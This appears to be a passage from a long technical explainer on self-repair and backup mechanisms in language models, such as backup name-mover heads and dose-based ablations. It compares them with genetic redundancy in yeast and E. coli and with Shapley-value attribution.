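Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backups. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, which favours networks that can work without any one part.

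In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind that was trained without dropout. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time by replacing it with values from 15 other prompts. They then measured the logit of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability.

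For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. A drop at least that large might be expected, since later layers may also depend on the ablated layer. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 increased the direct effect of the attention in layer 20. The late MLP layers, which lower the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

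Other components compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Ablation would therefore make a layer with a direct effect of 1 appear to contribute only about 0.3. For layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, and almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that lowered the logit less than they had before the ablation.

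These results show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components even without dropout, which would favour robust networks in the same way.

They also wrote down two toy models that match the competing explanations. In both, the output is y = x + f, where x is one component's contribution, normally u, and f is a later component's contribution.

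- Erasure: f = −x
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both models, so the change in y doesn't distinguish erasure from self-repair. With erasure, y is 0 before and after because the later component always cancels the earlier one. With self-repair, y is u both times because the later component supplies u when the earlier one doesn't.

### Heads that suppress copying

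McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Copy Suppression* what head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, leaving more probability for "war". To measure how much of the head's behaviour this copy suppression explains, they ablated everything else the head does. The KL divergence from the intact network was 76.9% smaller than when they ablated the head's whole direct effect.

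A head like this can cause self-repair without being a backup. When the name movers are working, the stream strongly predicts "Mary", and the negative heads suppress that prediction. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction, so the negative heads suppress it less.

McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's share of the self-repair by dividing the change in its contribution to the logit difference by the total change across all later heads. For example, if a head's contribution goes from −2 to −1 and the changes add up to 2.5, its share is 40%. The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

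The backup heads work differently. They contribute little before the ablation and push towards "Mary" afterwards.

| Type of head | Response when name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to it more | lowers its logit |
| Backup | attends to it less | raises its logit |

Ablating the name movers reverses the response of both types, and both changes favour "Mary". McDougall and colleagues couldn't fully explain what had restrained the backup heads. When they removed the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary", most backup heads hardly responded, so something else in that output must be restraining them.

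### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair on ordinary text in several model families by ablating one attention head at a time. In Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens of the model's training text and replaced each head's output with that head's output on other text. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect on it.

The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clear mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this.

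LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the final logits, is one mechanism that masks the loss of an ablated head. On the tokens where a head contributed most, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of the head's direct effect on average across many layers. This figure is a rough guide, because the ratio is extreme on some tokens and was capped between 0 and 100%.

Neurons that oppose a head can also mask its loss. Suppose a head adds x to the correct logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head and looked at the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer. On over 40% of the tokens they examined, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Which neurons compensate depends on the text. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron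 was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

For the backup name movers, Rushing and Nanda propose something closer to a dormant part. Several heads may be able to perform the same task. The earliest head to detect that the task is needed performs it and adds a signal that it is done, which keeps the later heads inactive. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal never appears and a later head performs the task.

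In a test, the backup heads began copying names when they were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have backups of this kind.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair mostly comes from constant opposition. Earlier experiments couldn't settle this because they only compared results with and without the component. Ahmad and colleagues instead weakened a component's signal in steps.

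Ahmad and colleagues had instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the margin by which the correct answer's average logit exceeded the wrong answer's. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two neurons with their activations on the partner statement reduced the average margin by 53% to 57%. They call these neurons the core.

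Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement being tested and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with any value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The term "dose" is slightly misleading, because λ measures how much of the original signal is left. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

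| Replacement | Value | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 1 |
| halfway to the midpoint | 5 | 0.5 |
| midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| value from the partner | 2 | −1 |
| zero | 0 | −2 |

In this example, zero ablation goes beyond removing the signal and pushes towards "false" twice as hard as the false statement would. Mean ablation can overshoot too. If the activations are 4.1 and 3.9 and the average over all statements is 3.5, mean ablation gives a dose of −5. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as far from zero as 5.1. Resampling leaves the dose near 1 if the replacement value comes from another true statement, and moves it to about −1 if the value comes from a false one.

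These uncontrolled doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. If later components respond in proportion to the dose, their response will vary between prompts even when the mechanism is the same. Ahmad and colleagues haven't tested this on ordinary text.

### What a negative slope means

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later parts of the network contributed at each dose. Most of these parts were single MLP neurons, and the others were smaller pieces of attention heads and MLP blocks. To measure a part's contribution, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where they had applied the same dose to the core. The contribution E is the resulting drop in the correct answer's margin. It is positive if the part supports the correct answer and negative if it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose the law

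E(λ) = own + γλ

A part's "own" contribution is what it contributes at a dose of 0, where the core no longer distinguishes true from false. This contribution can still differ between true and false statements. The slope γ is how strongly the part's contribution depends on the core's signal.

If γ is negative, the part pushes against the core, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. One neuron in Mistral's layer 31, for example, has own ≈ −0.4 and γ ≈ −0.4. It lowers the correct answer's margin by about 0.8 in the intact network, by 0.4 at a dose of 0, and by almost nothing at a dose of −1. If γ is positive, the part is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. It contributes less as that signal weakens, which adds to the damage.

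Counterweights, the parts that oppose the core, can end up supporting the correct answer. At a negative dose the core pushes towards the wrong answer, so opposing it helps. One neuron in Gemma's layer 38 reduces the margin in the intact network, but at a dose of −1 it accounts for 31% of the remaining margin on true statements. In practice it has become a backup, although it still responds to the core in the same way.

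### Constant opposition or a dormant backup?

The two explanations make different predictions at intermediate doses. In this table, the counterweight has the Mistral neuron's values, rounded. The dormant part is hypothetical and becomes active only once the core's signal is gone.

| Dose λ | Contribution of counterweight | Contribution of dormant part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
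| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.8 |

An experimenter who compares only the intact network with a dose of −1 measures 0.8 of self-repair whether a counterweight or a dormant part is responsible. A dose of 0.5 distinguishes the two, because at that dose only the counterweight has responded.

A part can contribute nothing in the intact network without being dormant. If own is 0.1 and γ is −0.1, the part's own support and its response to the core cancel at a dose of 1, so it contributes nothing. At a dose of 0, it contributes 0.1. A backup head could therefore look inactive in the intact network and still follow the law.

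Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 parts downstream of the cores. They had chosen these parts before running any doses, because the parts' weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Slopes were reliably different from zero for 68 parts, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the others had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

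They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contribution at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. The median error was 9% of the part's range of response.

This is weaker evidence against dormant parts than it sounds, because a straight line would also fit the made-up dormant part fairly well. A line fitted at the same three doses would miss the part's values at 0.5 and −0.5 by only 8% of the part's range, and would explain 89% of the variance in those values.

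Another of their tests separates the two better. Ahmad and colleagues left out the dose of 0, fitted a line to the other four doses, and predicted the missing value. Their median error was again 9%, while the dormant part in the table would give an error of about 38%. Most of the parts they tested therefore don't stay dormant until the core's signal has gone. A part that becomes active earlier, at a dose of 0.5, would give an error of about 8%, so this test can't rule it out.

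Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that a straight line fits best. A slightly curved function and interpolation between neighbouring measurements both predicted the held-out doses better. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds. In the four large models, they tested only one task and read the answer at a single token.

The weights offer some further support for a constant connection. Without running the network, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the core's output aligns with what each later part reads from the stream. Better-aligned parts tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But alignment doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative. It also correlates about equally well with a part's effect in the intact network, so it isn't specific evidence about self-repair.

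### Why the normalisation figures differ

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons they checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In all three, opposition turned into support, which normalisation can't cause because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

This result is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30%. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, and LayerNorm then amplifies what is left. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced an activation with one from the opposite kind of statement, which needn't shorten the stream. They say their result doesn't apply to deletions, which still need a separate control for normalisation.

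### Testing the law on the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the Mary-and-John circuit. Using pairs of sentences with the two names swapped, they applied doses to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten circuit heads in the next two layers. Seven heads followed the law, and all were counterweights. Five of those seven were backup heads, so at least some backups respond gradually.

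Two other backup heads didn't measurably respond. The last of the ten, negative head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also applied the doses to head 10.7. Much of the name movers' influence on head 11.10 had been passing through head 10.7.

Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by a backup head at −0.13. The two negative heads account for about 71% of the total of the ten slopes, compared with 39% of the self-repair in McDougall and colleagues' experiment. These figures needn't match, because the two experiments measure contributions differently.

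They also disturb the name movers in different ways. At a dose of −1, a name mover still copies a name, but the wrong one. If backup heads respond to a signal that some name has been copied, this copying could keep them inactive when a deletion would not. That would help explain the backup heads' small slopes, but nobody has shown it.

Ahmad and colleagues say their results do not rule out a part that has almost no connection to the core in the intact network and becomes active only after an ablation. They have good evidence for constant opposition in the true-or-false task and in head 10.7, but it is less clear whether constant opposition fully explains the backup heads.

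### What a single ablation misses

Under both explanations, ablating a component changes the output by less than the component itself contributes. Suppose component P adds 1 to the correct logit and the rest of the network adds 2. In one network, a counterweight also subtracts 0.7 while P is active. In another, a dormant backup adds 0.7 once P is removed. Ablating P lowers the logit from 2.3 to 2 in the first network and from 3 to 2.7 in the second, a drop of 0.3 in both.

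| | Network with a counterweight | Network with a dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| P removed | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Loss from removing P | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only the other part removed | 3.0 | 3.0 |

P contributes 1 in both networks, but removing it costs only 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would count as dispensable.

Removing only the other part distinguishes the two networks. The logit rises by 0.7 if that part was a counterweight and doesn't change if it was a dormant backup. Once the other part is gone, removing P lowers the logit by the full 1 in either network, which is why it helps to ablate components together as well as individually.

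The size of the error depends on the task. Self-repair hid nearly all of the loss for the three name movers, but Rushing and Nanda found that it usually hides only part of the loss on ordinary text. They expect self-repair to matter little for finding the main components of a circuit, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when an ablation shows only a fraction of their effect. It is a bigger concern for components near the cut-off. If self-repair is stronger for some of these than for others, an experimenter may keep less important components and discard more important ones.

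## Removing pairs and groups to expose hidden dependence

An experimenter who suspects that two parts back each other up can remove each one alone, remove both together, and compare the losses. The interaction between the parts is the loss from removing both minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. The toy cell, which grows at 10 when intact, gives these results:

| Removed | Loss from first alone | Loss from second alone | Loss from both | Interaction |
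|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 and g2 (isoenzymes) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 − 0 − 0 = +10 |
| Step from A to B, and step from B to biomass | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 − 10 = −10 |
| g1 and g3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 − 0 − 10 = 0 |

The positive interaction between g1 and g2 shows that each can back up the other, which single deletions did not show. The two steps in series have a negative interaction because blocking either one already stops growth, so blocking both has no further effect.

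Researchers call both patterns "redundancy", although they bias the results of single removals in opposite directions. When parts back each other up, the losses from removing each one alone add up to less than the loss from removing them together, and a needed part can look dispensable. When parts work in series, the sum is too large, as in the toy cell, where it is 20 although the cell's total growth was only 10.

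Geneticists call interaction "epistasis" and usually give it the opposite sign. In *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding*, W is a mutant's growth as a fraction of normal growth, and epistasis is

ε = W₁₂ − W₁ × W₂

For the isoenzymes, ε is 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so "negative epistasis" corresponds to a positive interaction here. The two measures also differ because ε multiplies the single mutants' growth rates, whereas the interaction adds their losses. If two unrelated deletions each halve growth, geneticists expect the double mutant to grow at a quarter of the normal rate, and ε is 0 if it does. In the toy cell's units, the losses would be 5, 5 and 7.5, an interaction of −2.5, so a mildly negative interaction can come from unrelated parts. The two measures agree, apart from the sign, whenever one of the single deletions is harmless, as in a search for hidden backups.

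### Lethal pairs in yeast

Two genes are synthetic lethal if a cell survives the loss of either one but not both. To test a pair in yeast, biologists cross a strain that lacks one gene with a strain that lacks the other, then check whether offspring lacking both can grow. Synthetic genetic array analysis automates this procedure, which made it possible to test millions of pairs. Yeast geneticists published a global map of interactions in 2004. By 2016 they had tested most of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes against one another and found nearly a million interactions. The double mutant grew worse than expected in about 550,000 of these and better than expected in about 350,000. *TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017) describes the public database that holds the results.

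Yeast has about 18 million possible gene pairs, so only around one in twenty interacts, and lethal pairs are much rarer than that.

Deleting a pair of genes may be lethal in one medium and harmless in another. In *Plasticity of genetic interactions in metabolic networks of yeast* (2007), Harrison, Papp and colleagues used FBA to simulate deleting every gene and every pair of genes from a yeast model in 53 media. They found 98 pairs that were synthetic lethal in at least one medium. Only 14% of these were lethal in all 53, and half were lethal in just one or two. A search in a single medium would miss more than half of the pairs.

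Laboratory results suggest that genetic interactions in general are more stable across conditions. *Environmental robustness of the global yeast genetic interaction network* tested 30,000 gene pairs in 14 conditions. New interactions appeared in some conditions, but most of the known ones stayed the same. The two results are compatible because the simulations counted only a complete loss of growth and covered only metabolic genes, and whether one metabolic route can replace another often depends on a particular nutrient.

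Harrison and colleagues give two examples of yeast genes that can compensate for each other. CHO2 and PCT1 belong to different routes for making phosphatidylcholine, a membrane lipid. In a rich medium, each route can make up for the loss of the other. The PCT1 route needs choline from outside the cell, so in a minimal medium the loss of CHO2 alone slows growth. SAM1 and SAM2 encode isoenzymes, and yeast lacking both genes can't grow in a rich medium. Adding the compound that both enzymes make restores growth.

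The CHO2 example shows that changing the medium can expose a hidden dependence without a second deletion, and this may be common. Harrison and colleagues examined 2,666 interacting gene pairs from laboratory screens. In 57% of the pairs, there was at least one of 31 conditions in which yeast needed one of the two genes even when the other was present. The researchers concluded that most of these genes have partly separate functions, and that their ability to replace each other is a by-product.

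### How well FBA predicts lethal pairs

Harrison and colleagues also built double mutants to test 17 of their predictions, each for one gene pair in one medium. In 12 cases the double mutant was dead or clearly sick. Several pairs were tested in two media, so the 17 predictions cover only 13 distinct pairs, and the model was right about 8 of them.

In two of the five failures, the double mutant did grow slightly worse than expected, but the difference was too small to see on a plate. In each of the other three, a third gene was probably compensating for the missing pair. For example, the model predicted that yeast without CHO2 and CPT1 would die in a rich medium, but the double mutant grew normally. CPT1 has a duplicate, EPT1, and deleting all three genes caused a much stronger growth defect than deleting any two, so the double deletion had missed a backup, just as a single deletion can.

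When Harrison and colleagues added results from the literature, 24 of the model's 49 predictions were correct. The model found only about 24% of the lethal pairs that biologists already knew. Some of the pairs it missed had a backup that is sufficient only in the model. Yeast dies if it loses both TDH2 and TDH3, but in the model, a third isoenzyme, TDH1, replaces them. Real cells make TDH1 in fairly small amounts.

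Later comparisons with large screens were much less favourable. *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding* compared predictions with laboratory results for 207,060 pairs of non-essential genes, of which 146 were synthetic lethal. FBA and a version of MOMA each found four of the 146, and two methods that limit the cell's total enzyme mass found none. Loosening the cut-offs didn't help FBA.

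Weaker interactions were also hard to predict. Among 71,994 pairs with high-quality data, no method found more than a third of the interactions at any cut-off. When 1% of the non-interacting pairs were wrongly flagged, the best method found about 12% of the 291 pairs whose double mutants grew worse than expected, giving about 35 correct predictions and some 700 false alarms. Szappanos and colleagues, who produced the laboratory data in 2011, had already found that FBA could detect only 2.8% of such pairs if about half of its predictions had to be correct.

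The drop from 24% to under 3% for lethal pairs may be due to which pairs biologists had tested. The 24% comes from just 29 known pairs, collected from many separate studies. Researchers tend to test pairs they already suspect, such as obvious duplicates, while a systematic screen also includes all the others.

FBA's accuracy of over 90% on single deletions in *E. coli* therefore gives little reason to trust how a model represents backup routes. A model can predict the effects of many single deletions correctly if it only captures which reactions have no alternative. To predict a lethal pair, it must also contain the right alternatives and no others, since one extra route is enough to make it miss the pair. Regulation may add to the errors. *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding* suggests that a double deletion changes compound levels inside the cell, which may trigger responses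 that evolved for other situations and make growth worse than FBA's optimum.

### Reactions that nobody had written down

Multiple knockouts can also reveal backups that the model lacks. In *Systematic phenome analysis of Escherichia coli multiple-knockout mutants reveals hidden reactions*, Nakahigashi, Toya and colleagues (2009) deleted several genes at once from the central carbon metabolism of *E. coli*, one of the most thoroughly studied parts of any cell. They grew the mutants under 12 nutrient conditions and compared the results with a model. The disagreements pointed to previously unreported reactions.

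One of these hidden routes appears in mutants without the enzyme transaldolase. Sedoheptulose-7-phosphate, which transaldolase normally uses, builds up in the cell, and two ordinary enzymes of sugar breakdown, phosphofructokinase and aldolase, start to process it. The cell doesn't switch on any genes for this, because both enzymes are already present and act on the compound when its concentration rises.

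Of the biological backups described so far, this one most resembles self-repair in a neural network, because existing parts respond to a changed input. FBA can't find such a route until somebody adds it to the list of reactions.

Even if every reaction were on the list, testing pairs wouldn't find all the backups. Imielinski and Belta (2008), in *Exploiting the pathway structure of metabolism to reveal high-order epistasis*, searched an *E. coli* model for minimal knockouts. Removing all the reactions in one of these sets stops growth, but putting any one back restores it. In the toy cell, the equivalent gene sets are g3 alone and g1 with g2. Imielinski and Belta found over 11,000 minimal knockouts in the *E. coli* model, a large majority with five or more reactions. The model can still grow after losing any four reactions from a set of five. Many of these sets may not hold in the living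 cell, given how badly FBA predicts lethal pairs in yeast, but they show how much a search limited to pairs could miss.

Exhaustively searching larger sets quickly becomes impractical in neural networks too. The attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs but about 481 million sets of five.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

An experimenter can detect some large groups of backups by restoring parts one at a time to a network that is already failing, without having to remove every combination. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* why restoration finds dependences that removal misses.

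Chen and colleagues compare two directions of activation patching. Noising inserts one component's value from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, and denoising inserts its value from the normal run into the corrupted one. They also describe three ways a component can combine its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The table shows each gate's output for two inputs that are both 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted one.

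| Gate | Normal run | One input corrupted | Both corrupted | One input restored | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output of an ADDER gate changes when one input is either corrupted or restored. The output of an AND gate changes only when one input is corrupted, and the output of an OR gate changes only when one is restored. The gates also match the signs of interaction. The isoenzymes in the toy cell form an OR gate, and the two steps in series form an AND gate.

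Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. This takes two searches, however many inputs a gate has. If five components back each other up, an experimenter has to remove all five to see a loss, but restoring any one of them brings the function back. The cut-offs for the two searches have to match, because otherwise an ADDER connection can pass one search, fail the other and get the wrong label.

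The gates also explain why a sufficient circuit can differ from a necessary one. In an example from the paper, A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. The smallest sufficient set is A1, A2 and either A3 or A4. But if A1, A2 and A3 are removed from the full network, A4 still activates the OR gate. Eliminating the whole output requires removing at least A3, A4 and either A1 or A2. Most methods for finding circuits look for small, sufficient sets by noising, so they tend to leave out backups.

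The analysis of denoising assumes that each gate connects directly to the output, and denoising can miss a gate that doesn't. In the toy cell, if we delete all three genes and restore only g1, the cell still can't grow because it lacks g3. Restoring only g2 fails for the same reason, so the test misses the OR gate. To find it, we would have to leave g3 in place and delete only g1 and g2, so we would already need to suspect that those two are the backups.

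### All 64 combinations of six neurons

If a group is small enough, researchers can test every combination of its members. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this for six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that, after "an", promote words starting with a vowel.

The researchers found the group without choosing the behaviour in advance. For each of ten million prompts, they used gradients to estimate which five neurons in each layer mattered most to the prediction. They then looked for neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and tested these groups by zero ablation on new prompts.

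The six neurons are in six different layers. On random prompts ending in "an", ablating all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the intact network, while ablating six random neurons did almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues also kept these six, plus four neurons that are important on many kinds of prompt, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers. The median KL divergence was then only 0.053. So the group is necessary and, within its layers, sufficient.

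To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues removed the other neurons in the same way and measured all 64 subsets on 100 prompts. Some of the results were:

| Members of the group removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| none | 0.06 |
| any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| all except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| all six | 4.56 |

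Anyone who removed these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. The interaction between the neurons in layers 5 and 14 is about +0.58, nearly all of the loss from removing both.

The neurons don't contribute equally, however. The one in layer 14 preserves most of the behavior when it is the only one left, and adding the one in layer 5 brings the KL divergence down to 0.07. Without the layer-14 neuron, the neurons in layers 5 and 12 together give a KL divergence of about 0.2. The layer-14 neuron's contribution depends on which others are present. Adding it lowers the KL divergence by at most about 0.01 if the other five are there and by 3.88 if none of them are. A Shapley value averages figures like these into a single number.

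Shilov and colleagues chose the 100 prompts because the group had passed the tests for necessity and sufficiency on them. This choice guaranteed a large loss without the group and a small one with it, but it did not guarantee the small losses from removing single neurons. Since the other neurons in these layers had already been removed, the experiment shows that the six can replace one another without them.

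Not all such groups have backup. In another group, which copies names and terms from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Small groups also leave most of what the network does unexplained. On new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group that passed their tests in at least one layer 10.3% of the time, compared with about 3% for groups with shuffled members.

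### Removing a community of attention heads

A large loss from removing a group doesn't by itself show that its members back each other up. Wang's ablation of five induction heads removed 60.8% of GPT-2 small's ability to copy random tokens. Wang also ablated a larger community of heads. Wang found communities by measuring how well the directions in which each head writes to the residual stream line up with those that later heads read. This method uses only the weights, so it doesn't need prompts or a chosen behaviour.

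One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. Ablating the whole community removed 94.7% of the copying score, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Wang repeated the test in six models and concluded that the community's other 25 heads, which do almost nothing individually, hold redundant machinery that tests of single heads miss.

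The figures are also compatible with no backup. The other 25 heads account for the remaining 33.9 percentage points. If each contributed about 1.4 points independently, ablating any one alone would have little effect, but together they would still account for the full 33.9. Ablating the 25 heads while leaving the five induction heads in place would help distinguish these explanations. A loss well below 33.9 points would indicate backup, while a loss above 33.9 would suggest that some of the 25 supply information that the induction heads need.

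### Joint losses below the sum

In the single-cell network Geneformer, removing several parts together has a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Many of these features match known biological processes, such as cell division.

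Kendiukhov chose eight sets of three features, seven of which came entirely from one biological pathway each. For each set, Kendiukhov removed each feature alone, each pair and all three from layer 5, in 200 cells, and measured the change in features at layer 17. On average, removing a pair had 0.74 times the sum of its members' separate effects, and removing all three had 0.59 times the sum. If removing each feature alone had an effect of 1, removing two would have an effect of 1.48 and removing three an effect of 1.77. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and seven were larger.

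Kendiukhov calls this "massive redundancy" and suggests that each feature carries a copy of the same information. But in Geneformer the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single effects, which is evidence against the features acting as backups for one another. If they could replace one another, removing them singly would do little and removing them together would do much more, as with the six neurons in Llama.

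The paper also concludes that the network has no logic gates that need several of these features at once, but the results don't support this either. Such a gate is an AND gate, and removing any one of its inputs already shuts it off, so removing several together causes a smaller loss than the sum of their separate losses. The near-absence of larger-than-expected effects is evidence against OR gates. A simpler explanation for the pattern may be that once removing one feature has brought a later feature close to zero, removing a second can't lower it much further.

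### When a cut-off makes independent parts look like backups

Parts can also look like backups when their contributions simply add up. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) analyses networks that treat an input in one of two ways, depending on whether a score is positive or negative. Several components, called carriers, each contribute to the score.

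Suppose three carriers each add 1 to the score on a type-A input and −0.5 on a type-B input, and the rest of the network adds a constant 0.5. The score is then 3.5 for type A and −1 for type B, so the network treats both correctly. The table shows the results for the type-B input after different interventions.

| Intervention on the type-B input | Score | Treated correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | yes |
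| one carrier ablated | −0.5 | yes |
| two carriers ablated | 0 | undecided |
| all three ablated | 0.5 | no |
| one carrier patched with its type-A value | 0.5 | no |

Each ablation raises the score by 0.5, so the ablations don't interact in their effect on the score. But if we count only wrong answers, single ablations cause no errors and the triple ablation causes one, so the carriers look like backups for one another. Patching any single carrier does change the answer, because it adds the wrong signal as well as removing the right one. An experimenter might therefore find that no single carrier is needed for the decision, even though patching any one of them can change it.

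Khemais found the same kind of mismatch in a small trained transformer. Patching the output of one MLP block changed the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the weights that produce it still left 57% of answers correct. Measuring the score as well as counting errors helps to distinguish real backup from the effect of a cut-off.

### When removing more does less damage

With all three carriers gone, the score in the example is 0.5 for both kinds of input. The network treats everything as type A, so it is always right on type A and always wrong on type B. Khemais calls this conditional collapse and gives a formula for the scores after a set of carriers is gone:

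score on A = m − q + d/2

score on B = m − q − d/2

Here m is the average of the two original scores, q is the average contribution of the removed carriers, and d is the difference between the inputs that the rest of the network can still detect. In the example, m is 1.25, q is 0.75 and d is 0, so both inputs score 0.5 after the removal. When d is small enough, the two inputs get the same treatment, and the sign of m − q determines which treatment. Removing more carriers changes q, so it can reverse the error.

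This happened in one of the trained transformers, which had to look up the value paired with a key. In format A the prompt showed the key itself, and in format B it showed a coded version that the network had to decode first. Ablating one attention head made the network decode the key in format A as well, giving the corresponding wrong answer 93% of the time, while format B stayed 96% correct. When Khemais also ablated the MLP block in the same layer, the network stopped decoding altogether, so format A was 99.7% correct and format B was almost always wrong. With both parts ablated, q had grown larger than m.

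The formula treats contributions as independent, but they often aren't, because an MLP block's input includes the output of the attention heads in its layer. Khemais's theory is more useful for explaining a reversal than for predicting one. Across 39 ablations of five small networks, a collapse with the sign of m occurred in 44.5% of the input pairs tested, but the conditions under which the theory guarantees such a collapse held for only 10%.

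The same effect is weaker for the neurons that respond to "an". When Shilov and colleagues removed only the six neurons, the median KL divergence was 4.99. It was lower, at 3.15, when they removed all the MLP neurons in the six layers except the four that are important on many kinds of prompt. Some of the other neurons were probably raising the probability of words that don't fit after "an", and removing only the six left less to counteract them.

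If removing a large group has little effect, that doesn't prove that every member is dispensable. In Khemais's network, ablating the head alone ruins format A, but ablating the head and the MLP block together barely affects it, so someone who tested only the pair would miss the head's effect.

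## Ranking parts when not every combination can be tested

Testing every combination of parts would reveal backups of any size, as well as cases where a second removal undoes the damage of the first. But n parts have 2ⁿ combinations, because each part can be present or absent. The toy cell's three genes have 8 combinations, the six Llama neurons have 64, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

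Exact calculation is therefore possible only for very small groups. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) does it for a single attention head divided into three parts, which have only eight combinations. The parts are the query and the key, which together set the attention weights, and the value, which holds the information the head copies.

Even a complete set of results would be hard to use. Deutscher and colleagues deleted random sets of three and four genes from a yeast model with 619 genes. They estimated that there were about 200,000 lethal sets of four, not counting any that contain a smaller lethal set. A biologist can't see from a list that long which genes matter most, so the researchers wanted a single number for each gene.

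### Dividing the growth among the genes

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s, divides what a group earns among its members. To calculate it for a cell, imagine starting with no genes and adding them one at a time. Each gene gets credit for the growth it adds when it arrives. That credit depends on which genes are already there, so the calculation averages over every possible order:

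φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of gene i, S is the set of genes that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the growth of a cell that has only those genes. The sum runs over all n! orders.

The toy cell grows at 10 if it has g3 and at least one of g1 and g2. Its genes have six orders:

| Order of adding | Gene that starts growth |
|---|---|
| g1, g2, g3 | g3 |
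| g1, g3, g2 | g3 |
| g2, g1, g3 | g3 |
| g2, g3, g1 | g3 |
| g3, g1, g2 | g1 |
| g3, g2, g1 | g2 |

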